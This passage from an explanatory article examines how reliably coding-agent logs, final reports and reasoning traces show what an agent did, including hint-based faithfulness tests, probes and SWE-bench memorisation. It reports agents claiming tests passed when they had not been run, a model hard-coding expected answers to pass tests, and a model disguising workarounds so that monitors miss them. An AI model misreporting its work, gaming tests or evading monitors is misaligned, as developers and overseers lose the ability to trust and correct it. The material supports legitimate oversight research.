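Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned step in order, and 1 if it contains none of them. Repair is positive if the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did. Suppose the agent in the date repair had planned to read the date code, edit it and run the test, and then reported an edit and a test run. The table compares the original session with one in which the agent did not rerun the test.

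| | Test run again | Test forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, run | read, write, run |
| Log | run, read, write, run | run, read, write |
| Report | write, run | write, run |
| Divergence | 0 | 0.33 |
| Repair | 0 | 0.5 |

With the test forgotten, the report fits the plan perfectly but fits the log only half as well.

In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents did not carry out 27.7 per cent of the planned steps on average. The average report referred to only 9.4 per cent of the session's actions. Repair was positive in 38.7 per cent of the sessions where it could be calculated, and it rose as agents departed further from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report drifts back towards the plan.

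They did not count how often a report disclosed a dropped step. Only 5.3 per cent of claims, or about one for every five reports, concerned something the agent had not done, so such disclosures were probably rare.

### What the matching could get wrong

The method makes a low figure like one in eleven almost inevitable, because each claim can match at most one action. The median report had four claims, while the median session had 59 actions. With those numbers, 93 per cent of the actions would be unmatched even if every claim matched an action. If an agent wrote "I fixed the date format in all twelve modules", the claim would match one edit and the other eleven would count as omitted.

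The last message may also cover only part of the session. SWE-chat sessions now average about thirteen prompts, and the agent's last message will often report only on the final one. But the study compares that message with the log of the entire session.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked a model to reconstruct the list of actions from the report alone. Its average score was 0.20 and its median was 0.14, where 1 is perfect. This score has the same problem, because a model that listed only four of 59 actions, all correctly, would score 0.13. Both results show that reports are much shorter than logs, but not whether the reports omit anything a developer needs to know.

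The drift towards the plan is more interesting, but part of it follows from how the measures are defined. If divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any series of steps that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log. Repair therefore can't be positive in these sessions, whatever the agent reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the relationship between divergence and repair held after they controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but controlling for length would not remove this overlap. The comparison also ignores which file an action affects, so a plan to edit `dates.py` would match an edit to `reports.py`.

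The researchers checked the language model's work by hand. The model was reasonably good at finding plans, though 33 of the 171 steps it extracted were not in the agent's text. It was bad at judging whether the log supported a claim. In a sample of 99 such judgements, it accepted 67 per cent of the claims, while the human coder accepted only 36 per cent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3 per cent of all claims lacked support. The true share could well be higher.

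Some of the rejected claims were plainly wrong. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. Another said it had created a pull request, but its log contained no command to create one.

Reports omitted about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's lines. The difference is small, but according to the abstract, omission did not depend on whether the developer later had to correct the work.

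### How often reports make false claims

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat and compared individual claims with the conversation and tool records up to that point. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37.24 per cent. They counted a claim only if the records contradicted it or it clearly went beyond them, so an agent that said it had made an edit was not marked down just because it hadn't tested the edit. They caution that the percentage describes their sample and does not estimate the rate for all of SWE-chat.

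They also studied what kinds of claims go wrong, using 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after 225 tests passed and the agent pushed the code to the wrong branch | The branch that the pull request uses |
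| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "All clean", based on a line that showed only that a check had run | The check's full output |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | A statement that one audio component caused the silence, which no test had isolated | A test of that component alone |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on the status of an older version | The version that is running |

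In most of these examples, the agent did real work and then overstated what it had accomplished. A developer who looks for the 225 passing tests will find them, which makes the false "Done" more convincing.

The shares may underrepresent errors that are hard to spot, because users had to notice these problems. The researchers could not classify another 56 challenged claims because the records did not show the state of the work. Even so, a good log can settle many of the claims in a report. A detector that Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60 per cent when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. These scores measure agreement with the researchers' labels, which may share some of the detector's errors.

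### How researchers test a reasoning trace

If the trace in the date repair says that `reports.py` already uses `dateutil`, the reviewer can open the file and see. But no entry in the log can confirm that this was why the model chose the library. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. They can't easily observe that process, so they usually test faithfulness by changing the input:

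1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as "I think the answer is A."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, reported the best-known result of this kind. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Both models are old now, but the method is still in use.

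A model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by repeating each question many times. Suppose a model chooses the hinted answer in 20 per cent of runs without the hint and 80 per cent with it. Then at least 60 of every 80 hinted answers, or 75 per cent, depended on the hint. This is a lower limit, like the 7 per cent calculated for the date repair. If 25 per cent of the traces for those 80 answers mention the hint, they disclose it at most a third as often as they should.

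How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. Most lines in a project's instruction file are meant to help, so a coding agent might follow many without mentioning them.

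*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) placed the same hint either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and found that the location affected how often the trace contained an explicit decision to act on the hint. Coding agents receive much of their input through tools, so findings from tests that put hints in the user's message may not apply to them.

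*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write code that passed tests it could see. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, the model often wrote a table of the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Its trace contained only generic remarks about debugging. Other training methods made the traces mention the table more often, but did not necessarily stop the cheating. A reviewer could still have found the table in the code.

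### Stated reasons and causes

Suppose the full trace of the date repair includes the line "The instruction file prefers established libraries, so I'll use `dateutil`." That wouldn't prove that the instruction caused the choice. The model might have chosen the library by default and cited the instruction because it happened to fit. The developer would have to replay the step without the instruction to find out.

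| | Trace mentions the instruction | Trace doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it changes the choice | The stated reason was a cause | The trace is incomplete |
| Removing it changes nothing | The model would probably have chosen the library anyway | No sign of a problem |

The trace shows only which column the session belongs in. If the agent mentions the instruction in its trace, the developer has a good hypothesis to test, but if it doesn't, the developer can't conclude anything until a replay shows that the instruction mattered.

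Hint experiments mostly concern the top row, because they start from hints that changed the answer. They reveal causes missing from the trace, but not stated reasons that didn't influence the answer. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score on their measure by listing every factor as an influence. A high score therefore wouldn't justify trusting every reason in a trace. Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

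An incomplete trace isn't necessarily misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, so any account of it in words has to be selective. A trace that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be incomplete in the way any short explanation is. This is a fair objection to calling every such trace unfaithful. The rest of the trace may still be accurate, but a reviewer can't use it to answer a question about the missing part.

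The text of a trace can also affect what the model does next. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on requests for which their answers almost always contained a particular element. When the researchers inserted text into the reasoning to steer the models away from that element, its frequency fell by 73 to 92 percentage points. The experiment does not show that every sentence in a trace has an effect.

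### GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces

An incomplete trace can still reveal that an agent is cheating. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can detect something about a model's behaviour from the material it is given. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which monitors saw the model's reasoning, its actions or both. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol, mainly because Astra's traces were shorter and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Some were nearly or entirely empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote longer traces.

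In one test, monitors tried to detect cheating on coding tasks. In short traces, Astra often described a workaround as an ordinary way of dividing code into modules, whereas Sol was more likely to say that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI says this is not necessarily deliberate concealment. Either way, a reviewer could mistake Astra's workaround for a normal design decision. With longer traces, the gap between Astra and Sol on this test largely closed.

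Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better in these tests than monitors that saw only actions. OpenAI can therefore learn much from the traces, but its customers see only summaries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before its release, found that up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

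METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) responds to the hint experiments by arguing that a trace can be useful without being complete. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad. A model can do only limited computation for each token it writes, so on a hard task it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Copying the answer from a simple hint doesn't require intermediate results, so the model can easily use the hint without mentioning it.

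Emmons and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with complex hints, which a model had to work through before it could use them. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, a later replication with newer models, found the same pattern. Every model followed simple hints without disclosing them, and did so more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, models chose the hinted answer about as often as they did without any hint.

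There is similar evidence from coding. According to Bürger and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that monitors could reliably detect cheating on coding tasks by reading the traces of advanced models. OpenAI's tests of Astra also support the reply. The model got better at evading monitors when instructed to, but it apparently could not hide reasoning that a task required.

Bürger and colleagues show that the reply has a limit, because a model may need its trace to reach the answer but not to take account of one particular fact. They tested this on difficult classification tasks, including the diagnosis of thyroid disease, using four open-weight models with at most 31 billion parameters. They considered only cases in which a model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct answer without a trace. Then they removed one fact at a time from the description of the patient.

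For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct thyroid diagnoses in these cases, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24 per cent. The model almost never used either fact in its written reasoning. It therefore could not have decided on the diagnosis first and written the trace afterwards to justify it.

The researchers also tried adding the missing fact only after the model had reasoned to an answer without it. This produced about 7 per cent of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry. The facts therefore seem to have affected the answer mostly by influencing the reasoning as it developed. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable about a fact when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it, but they have not yet tested this.

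The percentages come from small models doing medical tasks, so they don't carry over to coding agents, but the distinction fits the date repair well. The model probably needed some reasoning to connect the failed test to the month-first format, so its trace should be fairly informative about how it found the fault. A preference for established libraries needs no calculation, so it could have influenced the choice without appearing in the trace.

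The range of tasks that require written reasoning may also be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems and made them answer without reasoning text. It measured each problem's difficulty by how long people take to solve it, then estimated the difficulty at which each model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's system card reports the estimates as 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model's training data included similar problems.

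## What does the model use without writing it down?

A model that solves a mathematics problem without writing any reasoning works out the answer in its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally before it produces each token. Those computations also draw on what the model learned in training, which for a public project may include the fix the user wants. An agent's log contains neither the hidden states nor the training data.

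### Hidden states and probes

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the list with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to it. The model uses the final list to calculate the probability of each possible next token. The list after each layer is called a hidden state.

In the notation of the first section, hidden states are intermediate results in calculating the distribution P from the weights θ and the request xₜ, not an extra input. Anyone with the weights and the exact text could recompute them, apart from small rounding differences, but a developer who uses a commercial model has neither the weights nor the exact text.

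People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers train probes. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state h whether some property holds:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w gives a weight to each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts both until the score is high when the property holds and low when it doesn't. Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the property itself instead of detecting it in the hidden state.

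In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) used probes to study what a model represents about the code it is editing. They ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. Up to ten attempts at each task produced 22,714 sessions and 79,480 code edits. After each edit, they tested the new version of the code and used the results to label every hidden state they recorded until the next edit. They trained the probes on some tasks and evaluated them on others.

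The probe's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random moment when the code passes its tests than to a random moment when the code fails. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows the AUC from the best layer in each case.

| Property of the current code | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
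| Passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

As a baseline, the researchers also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these scored between 0.50 and 0.51, so the real probes were not just fitting noise. But the baseline doesn't show that the hidden states contain anything the log lacks.

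Every benchmark task starts from an unfixed bug, so the code always fails the tests before the agent's first edit. Suppose half of the recorded moments come before that edit, and the code passes in half of the others. A predictor that checked only whether the agent had edited anything would then have an AUC of 0.83, as high as that of Qwen's probes for passing tests. The true proportions may differ, but a log shows whether the agent has made an edit. Silva and colleagues did not compare their probes with a predictor that reads the log, so it is unclear how much the hidden states add to what the log shows.

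The results for parsing may have an even simpler explanation. On SWE-bench Pro, probes did almost as well with the first layer, where the hidden state represents little more than the current token, as with the best one. These probes may mainly have detected the programming language, which helps predict parsing because some languages fail to compile more often than others. On SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, the same probes had an AUC of at most 0.55. The probes for passing tests worked best in the middle layers and transferred better between the benchmarks, with AUCs of about 0.65 to 0.78.

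### Predicting code the agent has not written

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the code would pass its tests some number of steps later. They used only sessions of more than 50 steps for this, and report the following approximate AUCs for Laguna.

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

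They conclude that coding agents represent programs they have not yet written, up to about 25 steps ahead. This goes further than the evidence. The median session in the study had 52 steps but only two edits, so the code will often be unchanged 25 steps later. Some of the apparent foresight may therefore be information about the current code.

A probe could also have learned to recognise hard tasks, since a hidden state might indicate difficulty without containing any plan for the code. Silva and colleagues cite work by Cencerrado and colleagues in which a probe predicted a model's accuracy when the model had read the question but not begun to answer. Since the study includes up to ten attempts at each task, a stricter test would compare successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same task, using only moments before the first edit. If a probe could still tell them apart, that would be much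 better evidence of a plan.

### Information the model has but does not use

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present. In the date repair, a probe might show that the model represented the fact that `dateutil` accepts incomplete dates, but the model could still have chosen the library for another reason. To find out whether the fact mattered, a researcher would have to change that part of the hidden state and see whether the repair changed. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave such experiments to future work.

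Anthropic has done experiments of this kind, though not on coding agents. Its July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding representations that a model could put into words. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern in the hidden state that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later.

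The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

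Another experiment shows how a representation can be present without being used. The model read a passage in Spanish and then had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the language changed partway through. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answers in the first two. For example, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when the language changed. A probe for the passage's language could therefore succeed even in the two tasks that the swap didn't affect.

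### What falls outside the model's words

The patterns that the lens can find account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the hidden states, but they can affect the answer more than the rest does. The researchers split representations of intermediate concepts into the part the lens could find and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent.

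Some skills work without these patterns. The model can continue a text while keeping its lines about the same width, which requires tracking line length. During this task, the lens showed almost no numbers, and changing the patterns for lengths in the forties to those for the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same change moved one answer from 46 to 65. The model used line length in both cases, but represented it in a form related to words only when it had to report the length.

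Suppressing the strongest of these patterns also affected some tasks more than others. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that required an intermediate step it did not write down. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. In a summary of the research, Anthropic says most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, does not involve these patterns.

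A habit of using established libraries might work more like the line breaks, but nobody has tested this, and the researchers say they can't yet predict which tasks depend on these representations. The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, which may exclude a library name like `dateutil`, so a concept it doesn't show may still have affected the answer. People also can't make sense of some of its results.

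### A fix from the code or from memory

Training data affects every output through the weights θ, which usually helps the user. A model could hardly suggest `dateutil` if it had never seen it. But if the model has seen the answer to a particular problem, its success is much weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when the model has seen its answers in training.

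Memory is especially hard to rule out on SWE-bench because its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects whose fixes are public. Suppose an agent searches one of these projects, opens a file, changes three lines and passes the tests. The log could be the same whether the agent worked out the fix from the code, remembered the fix and opened the file only to insert it, or remembered which file to change and worked out the rest.

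A detail in the fix can still be evidence of recall if it would be hard to guess:

odds of recall after seeing the detail = odds before × P(detail | recall) / P(detail | no recall)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance, before we see the detail, that the model is recalling the fix, and that a model that recalls the fix always reproduces the detail. If a model working only from the code would also write the detail half the time, seeing it raises the chance of recall to 67 per cent. If a model working only from the code would write it once in a thousand attempts, the chance rises to 99.9 per cent. The two-letter change in the date repair would be poor evidence of recall, because almost any programmer could think of it.

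### Evidence that models remember SWE-bench

In an early test of recall, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models only the text of an issue (a description of the bug) and asked which file contained the fault. The best result was 76 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 53 per cent on projects outside the benchmark. Because the models could not see the files, the results suggested that they remembered something about the projects.

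However, the text of the issues may have contained some of the answers. *Agentless* (2024) sorted the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, by hand and found that around half already gave the location of the file to edit. The 23-point gap is good evidence of recall only if both groups of issues gave the location about equally often. Even then, a model that remembers where Django, a popular web framework, keeps its database code may not remember how its developers fixed a particular bug.

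OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) provides stronger evidence. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included the parameter and a guess that Django had added it "around 4.1 or 4.2". The parameter was new in 4.1. OpenAI could read the full trace, but a user with an ordinary log might have seen only the correct name, with no explanation for it.

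OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recall SWE-bench Verified tasks. It gave another model, GPT-5, the description, fix and tests for each task, and had it question each of the three for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. Given a short excerpt from one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that the fix added, including a check for a missing password that the excerpt had not mentioned. Claude quoted a code comment word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the problem and the fix, including the line numbers.

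GPT-5 knew the answers, so it could have given some of them away. A second judge checked for this in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the published examples. These examples leave little doubt that all three models had seen some of the fixes, but OpenAI did not publish how often this happened. The experiment shows only what the models could recall when asked. A model might solve the same task from the code without recalling the fix, or use a memory that the questions did not bring out.

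Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common such recall is. They gave each model a task's ID and a few pieces of the issue, then revealed more in stages. After each stage, human experts checked the reply for correct details that were not in the prompt. Every model showed some sign of recall on more than 65 per cent of the tasks, and produced details of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18 per cent. The first figure includes replies that only named the right file or function, which a model might infer from the issue. The second is better evidence of recall, although a model could still guess a short, obvious fix.

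OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of recall. However, in a later audit it estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Broken tasks also matter for the probe study, because if a test rejects correct code, the "fails" label gives the probe no useful information about the quality of that code.

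### Can an experiment tell recall from derivation?

The most direct experiment would train the model again without the fix and compare the results:

P(fix | θ, x, s) − P(fix | θ′, x, s)

Here θ′ stands for the weights of the retrained model. A large difference would show that having seen the fix mattered. Training a large model twice for one bug is impractical, so researchers use tests that need less compute.

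One is to change how the problem looks while keeping the bug the same. Chen and colleagues reworded the issues, renamed the projects' files and functions, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near the bug. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They confirmed that the rearranged and rewritten code still passed the tests it had passed before and still contained the bug. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved and how much the number of actions increased after all the changes.

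| Model | Original | Names changed | Everything changed | Extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | Not tested | 42.3 | 81% |

(Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall.)

Rewording the issue alone did not change the scores of the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points. Changing the names had a much larger effect. For the two models whose actions the researchers analysed in detail, over 80 per cent of the extra actions went into finding and reading code. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same fix both times.

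These results show that the models relied on familiar names, but not that they had memorised the fixes. An engineer who had worked on Django for years would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. The experiment can't distinguish that kind of legitimate expertise from a memorised answer. The new names might also be less helpful than the originals.

To check whether the changes made the tasks harder in themselves, Chen and colleagues tried GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems that appeared after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27 per cent) both with and without the changes, and they conclude that the changes did not make the tasks harder. But on SWE-bench Verified, the changes reduced the same model's successes by about a quarter. A similar drop on the new problems would be fewer than five, which chance could easily hide. The action counts are more convincing, since the changes increased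 the number of actions by only 8 per cent on the new problems, compared with 76 per cent on the old ones.

Newer problems also provide a test, because a model can't have memorised a fix that didn't exist when its developers finished training it. It may still have seen a similar fix in another project, or know the project well from older versions. Results on newer problems also don't show how the model solved the older ones. GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate fell from 46.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified to 17.27 per cent on the new set, but the new problems may be harder, so the gap doesn't measure recall.

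These doubts also apply to the harness experiments described earlier, many of which used SWE-bench Verified. Testing two harnesses with the same model keeps the training data constant, which removes the most obvious bias. But if the model has memorized a fix, it may succeed in either harness, and the comparison will then understate how much the harness matters on private code.

Where a developer has published a model's training data, researchers can search it for the fix. They can rarely do this for the models behind commercial coding agents, and downloading an open-weight model doesn't provide the data either. A search for exact text can miss a copy with different variable names or a discussion that explains the fix in words. If the search finds the fix, the model could have learned it, but may have retained nothing from that one document among billions.

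## Which model answered, and would it write the same code again?

The log entry for the edit in the date repair gives the model as `model-a`. That name is often enough to identify the weights θ that produced the edit, but it is only a label that the harness requested or the provider returned, and the provider decides what runs under it. In a quarter of the AgentLogs sessions, even the label is missing. Even if a reviewer were certain which model ran, that model might answer the same request differently a second time.

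### What a model name leaves open

| Cause | What happens | What the log would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | The name stands for the provider's current version, and the provider moves it to a newer one | The same name, unless the response includes a dated version |
| Silent update | The provider changes the serving software or a default, such as how much effort the model puts into reasoning | The same name |
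| Routing | The provider sends some requests to servers with a different configuration | The same name |
| Fallback | The harness or provider switches to a second model when the first is unavailable | The second name, if the provider reports it and the harness saves it |
| Compression | The provider stores the weights less precisely to save memory | The same name |

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but the companies hosting the models chose which build to serve, and the researchers had no record of which one they used.

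Compression is most common with open-weight models, because many companies host the same one and compete on price. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes a model cheaper to run but changes its calculations slightly. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, sorted 36 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a model) serving two such models. Of these, 26 followed the request's settings and either advertised 8-bit or 16-bit weights or stated no precision. The other ten served 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored a setting in the request. All 36 used the model's usual name.

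A simple precaution is to log both the model requested and the model the provider reports, as the auditing tool described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) does. A mismatch could reveal that the provider fell back to another model, or show which version an alias stood for. Even when the names match, the provider could have silently updated or compressed the model, or misrouted the request.

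### Anthropic's misrouted requests

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company had configured these servers for a much longer context that it was about to introduce. The postmortem does not report that the servers ran a different model, but the replies were worse.

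The routing error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on August 31. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", so once a wrong server had handled a request, the follow-ups usually went there too. One developer could therefore get poor replies for a whole session while a colleague with the same harness, model name and project noticed nothing.

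The misrouted share also varied with where a developer had bought access. It peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

Two other bugs overlapped with this one. One of them occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English replies contained Thai characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors. In a log, these errors would look like the model's own mistakes.

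Even with access to its own servers, Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, and it deployed the routing fix on September 4. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. A developer with only a session file had very little chance of finding the causes.

### Testing an endpoint from its replies

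A customer who suspects a substitution can send the endpoint many prompts and compare its replies with those of a copy known to be genuine. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem, testing the null hypothesis that both sets of replies come from the same distribution. With about ten samples per prompt, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 per cent across a range of distortions. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that the replies from 11 differed in distribution from those of the weights Meta had released.

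A difference doesn't prove that the host swapped the model. The host may instead have compressed or fine-tuned it or added a hidden prompt, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the choice of serving software alone could produce a false result. It also found that the test often missed subtle changes. The test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and usually close to 5 per cent, which is its false-alarm rate. It did no better than chance when the host substituted only a fifth of the replies.

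API-TAIL was designed for this harder case, in which an endpoint substitutes a few replies and honest hosts use different settings. It works in four steps:

1. Run the claimed model on each reply and calculate z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation. Surprise is high when the reply contains tokens that the model considered unlikely.
2. Adjust the assumed temperature, a setting for how random the model's choices are, until the scores average about zero. This absorbs differences in settings that affect every reply.
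3. Count the replies whose z is still above 3.
4. Compare the count with the number that the genuine model produces under a range of honest settings.

The table shows how the power of this test varies with the share of replies that came from another model, given 200 ordinary requests to an endpoint advertised as serving Qwen3.8-27B.

| Actual source of the substituted replies | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
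|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

On the 26 conventional endpoints, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. Its great weakness is in the last row. The last two rows concern the same older model on two hosts, yet with a quarter of the replies substituted, the test caught one 98 per cent of the time and the other only 7 per cent. When the researchers fixed the sampling settings and kept replies short, it caught both about equally often, so the developer's default settings probably hid the substitution. (The researchers mixed the replies themselves, so the results don't show how often real hosts cheat.)

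API-TAIL also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out Claude and the commercial GPT models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) needs only text. Models asked to choose at random tend to favour certain answers, such as particular numbers, and the method uses these biases to help identify them. But only the provider can supply a closed model's genuine replies for comparison, so a test might show that an endpoint has changed since last month without showing which month's model was the right one.

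None of these methods would tell the reviewer which model wrote the edit to `dates.py`. They need many replies, and the session contains only five. They also describe the endpoint at the time of the test, which would be after the session.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Suppose the reviewer somehow knows that the same weights are still running. They send the request from step 3 again, and this time the model makes the two-letter change. The usual reason is sampling. The model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ, and the server converts the scores into probabilities:

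P(i) = e^(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ/T)

It then draws one token at random. T is the temperature. Suppose the new line of code can begin only with `parser`, which leads to the library, or `datetime`, which leads to the two-letter change. If their probabilities are 70 and 30 per cent at T = 1, they become 84 and 16 per cent at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of `parser` approaches 100 per cent, so a temperature of zero conventionally means that the server always takes the highest-scoring token.

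That should make the output repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. The scores themselves can change slightly from one request to the next, because computers round numbers when they add them. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010
```

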